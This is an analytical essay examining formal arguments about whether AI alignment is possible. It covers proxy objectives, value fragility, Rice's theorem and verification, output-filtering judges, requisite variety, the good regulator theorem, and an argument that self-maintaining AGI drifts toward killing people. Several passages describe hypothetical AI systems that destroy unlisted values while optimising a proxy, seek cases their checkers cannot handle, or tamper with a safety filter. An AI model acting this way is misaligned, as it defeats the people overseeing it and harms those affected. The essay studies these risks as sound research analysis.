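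Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends online content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If none of them can fall below zero, utility is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only a proxy, the sum of revenue and engagement, raises each of those to about 7.1 and reduces diversity and well-being to zero, so utility is about 14.1. When they ran the example, utility rose at first and eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

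This counts against any target that includes only part of what people care about, but it doesn't show that alignment needs a bijection. The recommender has only four attributes to account for, and it can raise any of them. It does harm because it maximises only two, so giving it a separate action for each want would not help.

The target doesn't have to include every attribute at once. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was, then with a suitable proxy every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But it's hard to get a robot to leave alone the many things that nobody has listed. Russell reports a related result for assistance games, in which a robot generally avoids changing features of the world whose value it doesn't know.

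People can instead revise the proxy as the robot works. This guarantees nothing if the robot may waste resources, because it could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone could react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot wastes nothing and works slowly enough for people to keep up, they can guarantee an improvement by telling it to optimize the attributes that currently matter most to them, relative to the resources each one uses.

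Combining the two methods works even better. At each stage, people give the robot only the attributes that currently matter most and least to them, and it leaves the rest alone. The world then approaches the best feasible state, although the proxy never contains more than two attributes. This assumes that people always know how much each attribute matters to them, and that utility and the limits on resources meet certain mathematical conditions. Under these assumptions, a target can be very incomplete at every moment and still lead to the best result, as long as people keep correcting it.

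### A complete target with errors in it

A target can also include everything but get some of it wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies how much error is safe. In its model, researchers train an agent until its value function, which scores each state of the world, is close enough to the human one to pass a test. The agent then optimises the world with more and more power, so that the states it scores highest become almost certain. Its value function is "catastrophic" if this drives the expected human value to its lowest possible level, whatever optimisation method the agent uses.

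They first consider a world with finitely many states, scored from 0 to 1, in which the test limits the share of states where the two value functions disagree. If people give no state a perfect score of 1, a catastrophic value function can pass as soon as the test allows a single error. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, and two trains will crash if both of them turn:

| Switches | Human value | Agent's value |
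|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states but causes a crash. Twenty switches would give 2²⁰ states, just over a million, and the test would have to rule out an error in any of them.

People who are easier to please are safer. If they give some states a perfect score, a catastrophic agent has to be wrong about all of those states and at least one more. Otherwise it would score a perfect state at least as highly as the disaster and might choose it. If 20 states out of 100 are perfect, for example, the agent must be wrong about at least 21. (This assumes that people use at least three different scores.)

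When states vary continuously, like the positions of atoms in a box, no such test is strict enough. Here the test requires the two value functions to be within a small distance of each other nearly everywhere. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic value function can always pass, however small the distance and however few the exceptions. Such a function copies the human one but adds a very thin spike at the worst state. A random check will almost certainly miss the spike, but a powerful optimiser will end up there.

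Their third model matters most for the bijection argument, because the agent cares about every attribute that people care about. Both want more of each attribute, and they may differ only in how much of one they would give up for another. Suppose people value a state at 2a + b and the agent values it at a + 2b, where a and b are nonnegative amounts that add up to at most 10. People would choose 10 of a and none of b, which is worth 20 to them. The agent chooses 10 of b and none of a, which is worth only 10 to them, even though it values both attributes.

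Cross and colleagues prove that when the feasible states are bounded, how bad the outcome can get depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. For any point on the frontier, some agent that cares about all the right attributes will head for that point. In their example, an agent that runs a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but may still give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Such an agent always ends up on the frontier, so it wastes nothing. It can drive human value to its minimum only if the set of feasible states has an unusual shape.

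These theorems show that catastrophic value functions can pass the tests, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the function with the thin spike as unnatural. Some evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple functions, which would make such a spike less likely, but they could not turn this evidence into a probability. The results also describe what happens as optimising power grows without limit, which no real agent can achieve.

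The theorems do show that average accuracy is a poor guide to safety. In the railway example, an agent that swapped the values of the two single turns would be wrong about half the states but would still send both trains straight. The agent that causes the crash is wrong about only a quarter of them. Errors matter most in the states the agent ranks highest, because those are the ones it will bring about.

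A safe target therefore has to cover everything the agent can affect and people would mind losing, unless the agent leaves the rest alone or people can correct it in time. It also has to be accurate about the options the agent ranks highest, including how much of one good thing people would give up for another. The harder the agent optimises, the more accurate the target needs to be, so Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the highest-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. With twenty railway switches and one crash wrongly scored as the best state, an agent that always took the top state would cause the crash every time, while one that picked at random from its top 1% of states would cause it about once in 10,000 choices.

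### Whether there is a set of preferences to map from

All of this assumes that people have preferences that the target can match. In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that people don't have preferences in the form alignment needs. He says the usual view treats alignment as finding a map from a set of human preferences, X, to a machine's goal function, Y, that makes the two in some sense isomorphic. He thinks researchers focus too much on Y and the map and are deeply confused about X.

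His first reason is that people disagree, often completely. Some philosophers think the ideal future population is zero, while many classical utilitarians think it is very large. Any single goal function would conflict strongly with the values of many people.

Vinding's other reason applies even to one person. A brain holds far too little information to represent the world in detail, so nobody can have precise preferences about all of it, let alone about every future dilemma. A little new information can also reverse a person's view, which makes it hard to work out what someone would prefer if they knew more. Vinding gave up classical utilitarianism for negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering, after reading a modest number of arguments. He compares asking what we would want in the distant future to asking what our ancestors of ten million years ago would have wanted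 done about space colonisation.

Vinding's argument is almost the reverse of the bijection argument. *impossibility of anthropocentric alignment* claims that people have infinitely many wants and AI has too few actions to match them, whereas Vinding thinks that people have too few preferences to settle the choices a powerful AI would face. His case is stronger because it rests on the physical limits of the brain, which the bijection argument overlooks. Researchers also often leave X undefined, as in most of the 94 papers reviewed in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*.

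Disagreement rules out joint satisfaction for humanity as a whole, but not the other requirements, many of which concern matters nobody disputes. People with opposite views about the ideal population can both own a robot that makes tea when they ask for it. Where an AI's decisions affect everyone, people can sometimes agree on the same principle for different reasons, as when religious and secular people both support freedom of worship. Vinding accepts that people can give machines rules that embody a compromise, and denies only that such rules could express a will that all of humanity shares.

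Gaps in one person's preferences are a problem mainly if the map has to be exact. If the robot's owner has no view on which mug it uses, every mug is acceptable. When a gap matters, the AI can ask. Under Christiano's definition, an aligned AI would also try to clarify what its operator wants, weighing the importance of the decision against the nuisance of asking. Russell's machines likewise keep learning about people's preferences while they work, so nobody has to settle every future dilemma in advance.

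Asking people what they want works less well when their preferences change. Russell lists as an open problem whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the same person in 2035, or some average of the two. Someone who wants to give all her savings to a cause at twenty-five may regret it at forty, but a machine that asks her at twenty-five will learn only what she wants then.

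## Arguments from the number of possible programs and value functions

An AI can act on people's values only if some program represents them, at least approximately. Another argument from set theory is that almost certainly no program does, because there are more possible sets of values than possible programs. This time the comparison of sizes is correct, but the conclusion about human values doesn't follow.

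A program is a finite string of symbols. We can list all programs by length, and alphabetically within each length, so they are countable. Suppose the possible states of the world are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a value function assigns "yes" to each acceptable state and "no" to each unacceptable one. Every value function is an infinite string of yeses and noes, and by Cantor's diagonal argument there are uncountably many such strings. A program computes at most one value function, so almost all value functions have no program that computes them. If you chose a value function by tossing a coin for every state, the probability that any program computed it would be zero.

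A similar result holds for finite sets. An input of 10 bits, meaning ten 0s or 1s, can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 forms. A yes/no function gives one of two answers to each of them, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. But there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ programs shorter than 100 bits, because there are only 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 strings that short (one of length 0, two of length 1, and so on up to 2⁹⁹ of length 99). So fewer than one function in 10²⁷⁸ has a program shorter than 100 bits, whatever programming language we use.

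The functions that do have short programs include many that people would want to compute, such as "say yes to everything" and "say yes if there are more 1s than 0s". Most of the others have no pattern, so the only way to write them down is to list their answers one by one. Similarly, almost no real number has a program that prints its digits, but π and every fraction do. You can't tell from the proportion of numbers that have programs whether a particular number has one, and the same goes for value functions. To show that no program can represent human values, someone would need to find a feature of those values that prevents it.

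The physical limits on people suggest that they have no such feature. A person who answered one yes/no question every second for a hundred years would give about 3.2 billion answers, which would fit into 400 megabytes. Her values also cover questions nobody asks her, but she can only take in questions of limited length, so there are finitely many of them. Every function with finitely many inputs can be computed by a program, if only one that lists all the answers. The infinite version of the argument could apply only if her values settled infinitely many questions, including ones too long for any brain to hold.

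The program could still be too long to be practical, as Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap*. Yao claims that safe behaviour depends on a huge number of arbitrary rules, such as laws and cultural taboos, which can't be compressed because they follow no pattern. He concludes that no feasible neural network could store them all and still be capable. The proof sketch doesn't give figures for how much space the rules would need or how much a network would have. People behave acceptably with finite brains, and they look up the laws they don't know, which a machine can do too.

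### A proof that an aligned machine exists

Finiteness also supports an argument for the opposite conclusion, that an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) must be possible. The proof is nonconstructive, meaning it shows that something exists without producing it. For example, in any group of 367 people, two must share a birthday, but we can know this without knowing which two.

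The argument starts from what people could achieve with the best possible advice:

1. People can bring about an outcome by following a list of instructions. The lists they could follow have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and finitely many outcomes that people could reach in this way.
2. Given a ranking of these outcomes, at least one is best.
3. A lookup table, which lists an action for every situation a machine may meet, could reproduce whatever the advisers would do to reach that outcome.
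4. A finite circuit of logic gates can compute any finite lookup table, so there is a program that does at least as well as any human advisers could.

The second step assumes that people have a complete ranking, which Vinding would deny. The fourth step is open to an objection based on Cantor's theorem. A machine is an arrangement of matter, and if there are N possible arrangements, there are 2ᴺ functions that assign yes or no to each arrangement. Since 2ᴺ is greater than N, there is at least one such function that no machine can compute. A lookup table can therefore exist mathematically even though nobody could build a machine that follows it.

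Showing only that the function exists doesn't achieve the proof's purpose, even if a defender replies that the proof was meant to show no more than that. If no machine could compute any aligned function, an aligned superintelligence would be impossible in the sense that matters, even if many such functions existed in theory as lookup tables.

The objection is right that the proof has a gap, but it doesn't show that no machine can compute the aligned table. The fact that some functions have no machine doesn't imply that this one has none, just as the fact that most functions have no short program didn't imply that human values have none. A table's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to compute. A table of the sums of every pair of 500-bit numbers would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet a very short program can add any two of those numbers.

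The proof also works without the table. If people could follow the best list of instructions, the list is short enough for physical objects to store, so a machine that reads it out is physically possible. This machine would hardly count as intelligent, because it would read out step forty even if step three had gone wrong. A machine that could cope with unexpected situations would need good instructions for each one, and whether a machine could store them all depends on how much the situations have in common.

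Even a proof that such a machine could be built would not help anyone find it. If the best program is a million bits long, it is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ bit strings of that length, and the proof does not show how to recognise it.

The proof also ranks outcomes as if history stopped when people reached them, whereas people want things to keep going well. Ranking whole histories of a limited length instead of single states easily fixes this. A deeper worry is that things may be able to go well only if no superintelligence exists, perhaps because one would eventually run a disastrous physics experiment that people could never have managed. One reply is that a sufficiently capable machine should be able to hold back, and a machine that does nothing makes things no worse than they would have been without it. This argument is reasonable, but it supports only the very weak kind of alignment that a household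 robot achieves by never acting.

### Why no program can check every program

Even if an aligned program exists among many others, we may not be able to identify it by testing them. The logician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that this theorem covers only properties of a program's behaviour. A checker can easily tell whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, but the theorem applies to safety because safety depends on what the machine does.

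The theorem rests on Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a household robot is programmed to run some other program until it stops, then smash the kettle. The robot will smash the kettle if and only if that other program stops. A checker that could always tell whether a robot would smash the kettle could therefore always tell whether a program stops, which is impossible.

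Some of these programs are easy to write. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in order and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture states that no such number exists, and nobody has proved or disproved it. The program passes every test that runs it for up to a million steps, but certifying that it never opens the safe would prove the conjecture.

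Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this kind of reasoning to the question of whether an AI would harm people. Readers can easily take such results to mean that safe AI is impossible, but that is a different claim:

- No general checker: for every checker, there is some program that it gets wrong or never settles.
- No aligned system: every program is misaligned.

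Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is aligned, but this result is incompatible with the claim that no aligned program exists. The theorem applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack. If no program were aligned, a checker that always answered "misaligned" would be correct. Anyone who uses the theorem to show that alignment is undecidable therefore assumes that at least one aligned program exists.

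### Systems aligned by construction

A builder has to judge only the program being built, not every possible program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues base a proposal on this point in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They published a later version in *Scientific Reports* as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025).

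They assume that someone has already written a judge, a program that takes an AI's input and output and says whether the output is acceptable, and that every input has at least one acceptable output. By Rice's theorem, no program can tell whether an arbitrary AI will always satisfy the judge. But engineers can prove that some components have a property, then join them only in ways that preserve it. This method can produce infinitely many systems, each with a proof that it has the property.

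An ordinary neural network, for example, always stops, because it has a fixed number of layers and each does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the input is L bits long, a checker could in principle run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and give each output to the judge. In practice this would take far too long. An input of 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of text, has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible values, so testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

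A filter takes much less work. The judge inspects each output before the AI produces it, and if the judge rejects it, the system substitutes an output that the judge is known to accept. For example, the household robot could submit every planned action to the judge and do nothing whenever the judge rejected one. The combined system then satisfies the judge on every input, and nobody has to understand the network inside it.

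The guarantee depends on the quality of the judge. If the judge accepts too few actions, the robot will do little or nothing. If it assesses each action separately, it may approve "turn on the bath taps" and then "go out for the afternoon", which together would cause a flood. Melo and colleagues recognise a similar problem when a language model runs in a loop as an agent. Checking each output separately does not show whether the whole sequence is acceptable, and there may be no guarantee that the sequence ends. They suggest forcing the agent to stop after a set number of steps. This does not make the agent aligned, they note, but it does mean that a computer could in principle work out whether it is.

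### Machines that change and rulebooks that fall short

Gumbau Mezquita disputes that restricting machines to finite, halting ones solves the problem. He models artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) that can compute anything computable and rewrite its own code. If a verifier must be right about every such machine, Rice's theorem directly rules it out. He also draws on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent proof system that is strong enough for arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, leaves some truths unproved, and these may include truths about which machines are safe.

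To deal with finite hardware, Gumbau Mezquita uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. It follows that no procedure can certify every safety claim that holds across finite machines of all sizes. He accepts that a checker could in principle determine whether one fixed finite system is safe, although this could take impossibly long, but he argues that an AGI will not stay fixed. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next change.

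He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This is stronger than his theorem supports, because the theorem is again about all systems at once. Suppose the household robot can rewrite any part of its software except the filter. Its behaviour may change every day, but every version will satisfy the judge, and the proof takes one line. Gumbau Mezquita fairly describes such measures as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness, but they are still possible, and owners might happily accept a robot that can't rewrite its filter. Making sure that a very capable robot can't tamper with the filter is a serious engineering problem, which none of these theorems addresses.

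Pérez-Acle is more careful about what follows. He imagines a gatekeeper who reads the programs an AI assistant has written and decides which may run. He makes three assumptions. The programs can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory. The rules judge programs only by their visible behaviour. And whenever a rulebook classifies a program as safe or unsafe, there must be finite evidence for this that a machine can check. He then asks what such evidence can establish about three rules:

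| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | yes | no |
| Never let the public report depend on a secret | no | no |
| Give every customer an answer eventually | no | no |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | yes | yes |

A record of a program's run can prove that it opened the safe, but no record of a finite run can prove that it never will. A leak can be impossible to confirm because the report may continue under one secret and stop under another, and an observer can't tell whether a program has stopped publishing or is just slow. A time limit makes all the rules checkable, but a checker that is always right has to use essentially the whole time limit on some programs.

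Pérez-Acle also shows how small an uncertified safe program can be. For any n-bit rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, one can write a program that contains a copy of the rulebook, searches for evidence that the rulebook certifies this very program as safe, and opens the safe if it finds any. There can be no such evidence, because the program would then open the safe and the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. So the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The program is safe, but the rulebook doesn't certify it. It is only about n bits long, because it needs just a fixed amount of code besides the copy of the rulebook.

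Programs like this rarely turn up by accident. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs that refer to themselves, and found the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical". Yao would reply that the worst case matters most for advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong goal will look for cases its checkers can't handle. This is a good reason not to rely on average performance. But a gatekeeper that refuses every program without a certificate can't be exploited this way, and loses only the safe programs it can't certify. Pérez-Acle suggests no longer requiring a verdict on every program. The gatekeeper needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none it must refuse, and it may admit or refuse the rest.

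### Safe policies of measure zero

Another argument is that, even if safe systems exist, there are too few of them for anyone to find. Yao gives a geometric version. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so each network is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Measure generalises length, area and volume to such spaces. A line drawn on a sheet of paper has measure zero because it has no area. Yao claims to prove that robustly safe policies have measure zero among all the policies that a common type of network can represent. If so, a policy chosen at random would have zero probability of being robustly safe, just as a pin dropped at random on the paper has zero probability of landing exactly on the line.

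Two steps in Yao's proof sketch fail. Yao first claims that a small change in the parameters can always turn a safe network into an unsafe one, so the safe networks contain no solid region. Yao then infers that the safe networks have measure zero.

Suppose a network outputs a number, only outputs above 1 are harmful, and inputs stay within a fixed range. If all its parameters are zero, the network always outputs 0. If every parameter changes by a tiny amount, the output stays close to 0, so all the networks in a small region of parameter space around this one are safe. That region has a positive volume. The same is true of a more useful network if its outputs all stay at least some fixed margin below 1.

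The second step would fail even if the first were sound, because a set can contain no solid region and still have a large measure. For example, the irrational numbers between 0 and 1 contain no unbroken stretch, since any two of them have a fraction between them. Yet their measure, or total length, is 1, because the fractions have a total length of 0.

A set of measure zero can still have members. Each point on a dartboard has zero area, but a dart that hits the board lands on one of them. In the same way, whichever network training produces, the set containing only that network has measure zero.

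Yao adds a second theorem to deal with this, which states that a typical path through the space of networks, such as the path training takes, will almost never meet the safe set. This would follow if the safe set had at least two fewer dimensions than the whole space. A fly wandering around a room, for example, will almost certainly miss a taut, infinitely thin thread. But measure zero alone is not enough, because an infinitely thin sheet hung across the room also has zero volume, and the fly would pass through it on its way to the other side.

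Training doesn't choose parameters at random. Suppose it adjusts two numbers, x and y, to make x² + y² as small as possible. The only minimum is at x = 0 and y = 0, a single point with measure zero and two dimensions fewer than the plane. Gradient descent, the standard method, subtracts from each number an amount proportional to the slope, which is 2x in one direction and 2y in the other. If each step is half the slope, the method subtracts x from x and y from y, so it reaches the minimum in one step from any starting point. Training a large network is much harder, but the example shows why the size of a target doesn't determine whether training will reach it.

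The paper's own simulation also found safe policies. Yao drew 50,000 simple policies at random and counted one as safe if its probability of causing a hazard was below 0.01. Of these, 186 (0.372%) passed. *The Alignment Trap* presents this as support for the theorem, but a set of measure zero should have produced none. At that rate, a random draw of 1,000 policies would have about a 98% chance of including at least one that passed. Yao does argue that powerful systems would need a failure rate of one in a billion or less, and the simulation did not measure how rare policies that meet that standard are.

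Yao's last count is again of yes/no functions. With m-bit inputs there are 2ᵐ inputs and 2 to the power 2ᵐ functions. If only one function is safe, as the argument assumes, its share for 10-bit inputs is one in 2¹⁰²⁴. But if just 24 of the 1,024 inputs needed a particular answer and either answer would do for the rest, one function in about 17 million would be safe. *The Alignment Trap* gives as its example of the single safe function one that answers 0 to every input. That function is one of the easiest to program, even though it is only one among 2¹⁰²⁴.

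### The claim that most goals are bad

Counting arguments also appear in more informal warnings about AI. The reasoning is that an AI could have vastly many goals, very few of which leave room for people to flourish, so a powerful AI will almost certainly have a goal that is bad for us. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, attributes this reasoning to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation he founded. Gyges quotes a passage about minds that take a million bits to specify, which says that any claim that some such mind has a given property "has 2^(1,000,000) chances to be true". Another passage says that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however people train it.

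The first passage supports a claim about what is possible. Among so many minds, it is plausible that at least one is both very intelligent and devoted to making paperclips. The second passage makes a claim about probability, and the number of possible minds isn't enough to establish it. Gyges compares this second argument to the creationist argument that evolution could never have found a working protein among so many useless ones. Evolution can modify existing proteins instead of drawing new ones at random. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% similar, so it could reach one by modifying the other. Training also starts from earlier systems and uses data that people produced. An untrained network with random parameters just outputs noise, so nobody is going to build the minds that a random draw would give us.

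A probability requires a distribution, an assignment of chances to the different possibilities. Of the 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that give a yes or no answer for each of 1,024 inputs, one returns "no" for every input. If you choose a function at random, with equal chances for all, the probability of getting that one is one in 2¹⁰²⁴. If you instead write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, and some 20-bit program computes this function, the probability is at least one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The probabilities differ because the way of choosing has changed, while the set of functions is the same. If a list contains infinitely many goals, they can't all have the same chance, because the chances would add up to more than 1 if each were positive and to 0 if each were zero.

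A forecast about an AI's goals depends on what training tends to produce, and Gyges is right that we can't infer this from the number of possible goals. But it doesn't follow that training tends to produce good goals. Human data contains plenty of cruelty and deceit, and an AI can know a lot about human values without having them. Gyges allows that careless developers could still cause a disaster. He is less fair to his opponents when he claims that they have no real reason for their confidence apart from the counting argument. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete targets is a reason for concern that doesn't assume anyone picks goals at random.

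## When the number of available actions does limit control

Counting an agent's available actions can show that it must fail, but only together with a description of what each action achieves. The law of requisite variety combines the two. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set it out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control in machines and living things.

### The law of requisite variety

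Ashby presents control as a table. Each row is a disturbance, something that could upset the system. Each column is a response available to the regulator, the part that controls the system. Each cell gives the resulting outcome. The regulator sees the disturbance, then picks a response to make the outcomes vary as little as possible.

Suppose a room stays at 20 degrees on a mild night, and colder weather can lower this by any whole number of degrees up to 11. Counting the mild night, that makes twelve disturbances. A heater has three settings: off, low (which adds 4 degrees) and high (which adds 8). The full table would have twelve rows, which are grouped in fours here:

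| Degrees lost | Off | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 20 to 17 | 24 to 21 | 28 to 25 |
| 4 to 7 | 16 to 13 | 20 to 17 | 24 to 21 |
| 8 to 11 | 12 to 9 | 16 to 13 | 20 to 17 |

The law's one condition is that different disturbances must give different outcomes when the response is the same. The heater meets it because, on any one setting, a colder night always means a colder room.

Each setting produces a given temperature, such as 18 degrees, on at most one of the twelve kinds of night, so the three settings together produce it on at most three. Three temperatures can therefore cover at most nine kinds of night, so covering all twelve takes at least four temperatures, whatever the strategy. Using off for the first four rows, low for the next four and high for the last four achieves this minimum, leaving 17, 18, 19 and 20 degrees. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave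 at least r/c outcomes.

Taking logarithms turns the division into subtraction. In bits (logarithms to base 2), twelve disturbances have a variety of about 3.58 and three responses a variety of about 1.58, so the outcomes have a variety of at least 2 bits, which is four outcomes. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where D stands for the disturbances, R for the responses and E for the variables that the regulator is trying to protect. K is the variety that buffering removes before the regulator does anything. If insulation reduced the twelve possible heat losses to six, K would be 1 bit and the minimum would fall to two temperatures. Without any buffering, holding the room at exactly one temperature would take at least twelve settings.

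A regulator needs enough responses and enough information to select the right one. If a heater's thermometer can only distinguish "cold" from "mild", twelve settings give no better control than two. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), Ashby related his law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about how much noise a correction channel can remove.

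This limit on what a finite set of actions can do is sound. It applies to small finite sets and shows exactly what goes wrong, unlike the argument that finitely many actions can't match infinitely many wants.

### When one action handles many disturbances

The condition often fails. A closed window keeps out traffic noise, rain, wasps and bonfire smoke, so one response deals with all four. If each response can turn up to four disturbances into the same outcome, then with three responses and twelve disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes falls from four to one.

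People also don't care about every difference between outcomes. If the owner is comfortable anywhere from 17 to 20 degrees, she doesn't mind which of the four remaining temperatures she gets, so the heater's three settings are enough for all twelve kinds of night.

A limit remains even then. Each setting keeps her comfortable on four of the twelve kinds of night, so a heater with only two settings would leave her uncomfortable on at least four. To handle every disturbance, the number of responses multiplied by the largest number of disturbances any one response can handle must be at least the total number of disturbances. Anyone who wants to show by counting that an AI can't do this needs to know how many responses it has and how many disturbances each can handle, but arguments about alignment usually give only the number of things that could go wrong.

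The number of responses is also easy to underestimate. A robot with four actions has 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways to act over ten steps. Only the sequences it can finish before the harm is done count as responses, so speed can matter as much as the number of actions. A single response can also cover an unlimited number of cases. For example, a filter can block any number of a robot's plans by making it do nothing instead.

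### The good regulator theorem

Another of Ashby's results seems to revive the idea of an exact match. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) state that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". Taken literally, this would mean that a controller needs a separate part for everything it controls. The paper has over 1,700 citations, according to Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024).

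The theorem itself proves much less. It starts with a set of system events, each with a fixed probability, and a set of regulator events. A system event and a regulator event together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and highest if all outcomes are equally likely.

Suppose that when the room loses 4 degrees, the heater sometimes runs on low, which gives 20 degrees, and sometimes stays off, which gives 16. If 20 degrees is the more common temperature overall, always running on low makes the temperatures less spread out and so lowers the entropy. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes. If it mixes responses that lead to the same outcome, we can always use one of them instead without changing the entropy. The result is a regulator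 with exactly one response to each system event.

So the simplest optimal regulator's responses are a function of the system's events, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the result correct but trivial. The function doesn't have to be an injection, since the heater gives the same response to four different heat losses. It can even be constant. If a closed window keeps a room silent whatever the traffic, a window painted shut is an optimal regulator of the noise and, by this definition, a model of the traffic.

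Conant and Ashby's theorem counts a regulator as optimal if it minimizes the entropy of outcomes, even if those outcomes are bad. A faulty heating system that kept the room at exactly 5 degrees would qualify, because the temperature would have zero entropy. Conant and Ashby also describe another test of success, whether the outcome always falls within a set of good events, but their theorem doesn't use it. They accept that some optimal regulators are not models, and say that these are all unnecessarily complex.

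Alignment researcher John Wentworth suggests in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that Conant and Ashby's paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen in mathematics. When people say that a machine models its surroundings, they usually mean that it uses the data it has to infer facts it can't observe. A regulator can meet Conant and Ashby's definition without doing this.

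Wentworth repairs the theorem in two steps. First, the regulator sees only some data about the system. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* discusses this version in detail. Second, the regulator must store what it has learned in a limited memory before it finds out its task. Suppose a robot looks round the house in the morning, can keep only brief notes, and hears at noon what its owner wants. If she might ask for almost anything, the notes must keep everything the robot has learned that could matter to any request. The shortest such notes amount to a model of the house. If she only ever asked about the window, the robot could just note whether it was open.

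Researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, which suggests that the 1970 theorem does not extend far beyond its original setting. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show that an observer can nevertheless interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as if it had a model. This is a claim about how we can describe the agent, so it doesn't imply that an engineer should build a model into it.

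None of these results requires a controller to match the world one to one. They also concern only what a controller has to know, not whether it pursues good outcomes or shares people's concepts.

### Finite hardware and an unbounded world

Remmelt Ellen, drawing on the work of his mentor Forrest Landry, uses a mismatch in size to argue that nobody can keep an AGI safe in the long run. By AGI he means machinery that can maintain itself and produce its own parts without people. His argument has six steps:

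1. To stay aligned, an AGI has to keep detecting its effects on the world, comparing them with its values and correcting any errors.
2. It has finitely many components for doing this, but their interactions with the world are in effect uncountable, so it can track only a tiny fraction of them.
3. Adding components doesn't help, because the number of possible interactions grows at least exponentially.
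4. Feedback can turn some of the tiny effects that it misses into large ones.
5. Over time, the effects that last are those that help the hardware survive and replace its parts.
6. Hardware needs conditions that people can't survive, such as the extreme temperatures used to make it, so the AGI ends up killing everyone. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

The law of requisite variety depends on how many disturbances a single response can handle, which the first three steps leave out. A thermostat controls the average air temperature in a living room by switching a heater on and off, without tracking any of the roughly 10²⁷ air molecules. The number of interactions matters only if a great many of them would cause harm and no manageable set of responses could deal with them.

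Ellen recognises this gap. He writes that control is always incomplete, and that the question is whether enough control is possible. But he doesn't estimate how much is possible or how much is necessary, and he leaves out the formal reasoning for brevity.

A controller can sometimes act before an error occurs. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. The temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in its skin detect the cold and its body responds before the blood has cooled. Likewise, an AGI could shut down a factory before the factory released a poison, without working out where each molecule would go.

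The fifth step is stronger because it doesn't depend on the number of interactions. Any system of checks lets some changes through, and those that help the hardware spread will become more common, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind. This is a reason to expect that the errors won't cancel out.

One commenter on the argument replied that an aligned AGI would notice this danger and choose a policy that avoids it, and that it could also design a successor with enough error correction that its copies would almost never become corrupted. Error correction can be very effective. If each stored copy of a bit has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of seven is wrong about 35 times in a trillion.

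Ellen answered that this assumes the ability he disputes. A stored bit is easy to check because it has a definite intended value. It is much less clear what counts as an error in something a neural network has learned, and a method that protects the bits won't detect a harmful plan stored in them perfectly. This is a good objection to relying on error correction alone.

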